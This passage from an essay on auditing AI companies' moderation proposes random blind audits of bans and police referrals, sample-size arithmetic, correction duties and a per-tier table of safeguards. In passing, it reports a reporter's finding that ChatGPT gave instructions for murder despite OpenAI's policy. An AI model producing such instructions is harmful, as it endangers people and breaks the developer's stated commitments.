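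Companies need both appeals and audits, and the results of each should inform the other. When a reviewer reverses a ban, the company should check whether the same error affected other people. If tanwe's account is accurate, OpenAI should search for everyone it banned for handling security résumés and reopen those cases without waiting for appeals. When an audit finds a pattern of mistakes, the company should reopen every case that fits it, including those outside the sample, as Michigan eventually did.

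### How to run the audit

An audit begins with a complete list of the sanctions imposed over some period, including those nobody appealed. The auditor draws cases from the list at random. If the company chose the cases, it could leave out the embarrassing ones, perhaps without meaning to.

Each kind of violation needs its own audit sample. Suppose 95% of a company's bans are for bulk fake accounts, of which 0.1% are wrong, and the other 5% are for planning violence, of which 20% are wrong. The overall error rate is about 1.1%, which would reassure most people but hide how often novelists and others are wrongly banned for planning violence.

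The reviewers should judge the cases blind. The auditor removes the classifier's score and the company's decision, then mixes the banned accounts with similar ones that the company left alone. Otherwise the reviewers would know that every account had been banned, and might just agree. Two people judge each case separately, and a third settles disagreements. The auditor should publish how often the first two disagree, because if trained reviewers with plenty of time can't agree about Mara's chapter, software shouldn't ban her for it.

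Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell". In a sample of 300 bans, they might find 10 that were clearly wrong and 40 that they couldn't decide. The error rate would then be between 3% and 17%, and the company should publish that range. The company could narrow the range by asking some of the 40 users what they had been doing.

Next, the auditor compares error rates across languages and groups of users. A company usually knows what language someone writes in and can often tell whether they are writing fiction, treating patients or testing a client's security. It may not know their religion or ethnicity, and it shouldn't collect either for the audit. Instead, it can run paired tests. It gives the classifier the same story in English and Arabic, or changes only the characters' names, and counts how often the result changes.

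Missed violations are much harder to find. In the earlier example of 100 million users, the classifier failed to flag 100 people who were planning violence. An auditor who read 10,000 unflagged accounts at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one of them. It would be better to read accounts that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely to be. If 50 of the 100 people were among 50,000 such accounts, reading 3,000 of those at random should turn up about three. The auditor can also plant realistic threats in the system and check whether people later arrested for attacks had accounts that the company dismissed. None of these methods gives a complete count, so a company should be much less confident in its estimate of false negatives than in its estimate of false positives.

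Auditing also intrudes on privacy, but reviewing a few thousand cases a year intrudes much less than routine monitoring, and the company can remove names first. Only staff whom the law allows to handle suspected child abuse images can audit cases that involve them.

### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen bans and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all the company's bans were wrong, each case in the sample would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of 300 right ones in a row would be

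0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if the true error rate were 1%, and even less likely if it were higher, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the rule of three says that if *n* cases contain no errors, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean cases.

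A random sample of 300 bans gives almost as precise an estimate of the error rate for 11 million bans as for 30,000. But a 1% error rate across 11.4 million bans would mean 114,000 people wrongly banned, so a company that bans on that scale should aim for a rate much lower than 1%.

If the auditor finds one error in 300 cases, they can only say that the error rate is below about 1.6%. If they find three, they can only say it is below about 2.6%. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If 15 of the 300 cases were in Polish and all were correct, the error rate for Polish speakers could still be as high as 18%. A company that wants to vouch for its bans in ten languages needs about 300 cases in each.

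The audit is affordable. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every case, 300 cases take 200 hours. Reviewing 300 cases in each of ten languages would take 2,000 hours, a little more than a year's work for one person. Doing this twice a year would mean hiring two or three people.

The calculation is correct only if the reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only 60%, finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 shows that the true rate is below about 1.7%. The auditor can measure the share that reviewers catch by planting cases with known answers.

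The company should decide before it sees the audit results what error rate would make it stop automatic bans. Otherwise, it can find a reason to accept a bad result. Suppose it tolerates a 1% error rate, checks 300 new bans each month, and will stop if it finds seven or more mistakes. A system with a true error rate of 1% would trigger a stop by chance in about 3% of months, and a system with a 5% rate would trigger one more than 99% of the time. But a system with a 2% rate would pass in about six months out of ten, so a company that needs to distinguish 2% from 1% needs a larger sample.

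If the company stopped automatic bans, it could still block attackers by having software freeze accounts while people decided on each ban. It would also recheck the bans imposed since the last good audit result. The acceptable error rate should be much lower for harsher sanctions.

### What companies publish now

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the companies it covers to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. The published figures should therefore reflect, at least in part, even automated bans that nobody appeals.

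The introductions to the two companies' reports don't include the figures. In its cover letter for 2025, OpenAI writes that human oversight and safeguards supplement its automated tools, and it refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the data. Anthropic puts its figures in separate templates. A company should put the error rate for each sanction on the first page and explain the calculation. An accuracy rate based on successful appeals would have the same faults as Anthropic's reversal figures.

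The definitions can also mislead people who do open the spreadsheets. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension total includes people who never lost access. For the median time in a category, it takes the median of the subcategory medians, without weighting them by volume. Suppose a category had three subcategories, one with 10,000 reports and a median of one hour, and two with five reports each and medians of 40 and 50 hours. The published median would be 40 hours, although OpenAI handled at least half of all reports in about an hour.

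Anthropic's newest child-safety figures are more useful to an auditor. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them and its classifier for new images produced 2,018. The classifier's share comes to about 11 reports a day, so Anthropic could recheck every one. (The three categories it lists add up to 254 fewer than the total, and the page has no explanation for the difference.)

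OpenAI's Community Safety Report could be a real improvement. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, and OpenAI promises another every six months. It is supposed to cover how well the company's safeguards work. But Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or automatically ended chats, referrals by country, or error rates for its age estimates. The most valuable table would be a short one counting the referrals where police found a real danger, those where they found none, and those where OpenAI never heard back.

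*AI Accomplices?*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, was published in November 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), it examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say publicly about violent content. Reading a company's public statements can reveal promises it hasn't made, and comparing its promises with its product's behaviour can reveal broken ones. Aaronson and Moreno's earlier paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, contrasted OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT may not produce violent content with a reporter's discovery that it had given instructions for murder. Neither method can measure how often a company bans or reports the wrong person, because that requires access to the cases.

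Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do about threats, but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard. In one of his examples, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man later said he had been joking, and the police hadn't arrested him by early September. Anthropic had good reason to take the threat seriously, but outsiders can't tell whether the software took three days to flag it or the flag sat in a queue over the weekend. The company was also judging a threat against its own staff, so someone independent should have checked the record afterwards.

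A recommendation from Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt would suit such cases. In its 2023 report, the commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings, fairness and bias. It also wanted the rules and algorithms to be open to independent experts. Those recommendations concerned government, and an AI company that published its rules and algorithms in full would help phishing gangs. An auditor sworn to confidentiality could examine the same material and publish only the error rates. Outside auditors also have less reason to stop looking when the results could be embarrassing, which Idaho did during the lawsuit over its care budgets.

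### When the company can't tell the user yet

Telling Mara about a ban straight away does little harm. Telling a man that the police have his messages about killing his ex-girlfriend could put her in greater danger, and telling a child abuser that he has been reported gives him time to destroy evidence. The company may have to delay the notice for these two tiers.

A company that delays telling a user about a referral should still tell them eventually. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* describes a reasonable rule for a similar situation. When a government asks for someone's data, Anthropic tells that person unless it believes the law forbids it or there is an emergency involving imminent serious harm. A company could treat its own referrals the same way and tell the user once the danger has passed. Ninety days would be a sensible default, which the company could extend if the police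 gave a specific reason in writing and a senior employee approved each extension. Some child-protection investigations take much longer, so in those cases the company should check with the police before notifying the user.

Users should get this notice even if the police never contacted them. A report that led to no action may still be in a police file, and users can't ask to correct a report they don't know about.

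If the company discovers a mistake in a report, it should immediately tell every agency that received the report, including any to which the first one passed it, without waiting for the user to complain. The correction should explain what was wrong, for example that the messages came from a novel, and ask each agency to confirm receipt. In the EU, Article 19 of the GDPR already requires a company that corrects inaccurate personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty is clearer for a wrong name or address than for a statement like "this user seems dangerous", which a company might argue was an opinion and therefore can't be inaccurate.

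Other people may need the correction too. OpenAI already tells some parents about bans and is working on alerts for temporary pauses of teenagers' accounts, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. A teenager whose account is restored after a mistaken pause could still be in serious trouble at home, so the company should send the parents a second message that clearly admits the error.

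Finally, the company has to decide what to do with the account. Google kept the San Francisco father's account closed even after police had cleared him over the medical photographs. A decision not to charge someone should count as important new evidence, though it isn't proof of innocence and the company may have other reasons for a ban. Someone who took no part in the original decision should then review the case within days. Until then, the company should keep the conversations, because they may be the only proof that the user was writing fiction.

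### What each tier needs

The table's entries are proposals, except those marked "EU" or "US", which are existing legal duties. The EU duties don't cover every service or every ban.

| | Limits within a conversation | Account restrictions | Child-protection reports | Police referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | On screen, immediately | Reasons for the decision (EU), with the message behind it | Delayed until it can't endanger a child or an investigation | Delayed by 90 days, or longer for written reasons |
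| Who reviews | Software; the user can report a mistake | A person on appeal (EU), who took no part in the original decision | A person before reporting, except for exact matches; a different person on appeal | Two people before referral, or one if minutes matter; a different person on appeal |
| Deadline | None; the user can try again at once | One day for a hold, one week for an appeal | Report as soon as reasonably possible (US); correct mistakes immediately | Check urgent referrals immediately afterwards; correct mistakes within an hour and tell every recipient (EU, for inaccurate data) |
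| Interim relief | A new chat, and a crisis line where relevant | Access to read and download existing work | Once notified, access to unrelated files | Once notified, access to existing work; no permanent ban until review |
| Records kept | Counts of blocks and reported mistakes | The conversation, the score, the rule, and who decided | The report's contents for one year (US), and which files a person opened | Both sides of the chat, the reasons, every agency told, and the outcome |
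| Audit | Monthly random sample, by subject and language | Published error indicators for automated tools (EU); random samples by violation and language | Every classifier report, and a random sample of exact matches | Every referral, and a sample of serious cases that reviewers dismissed |
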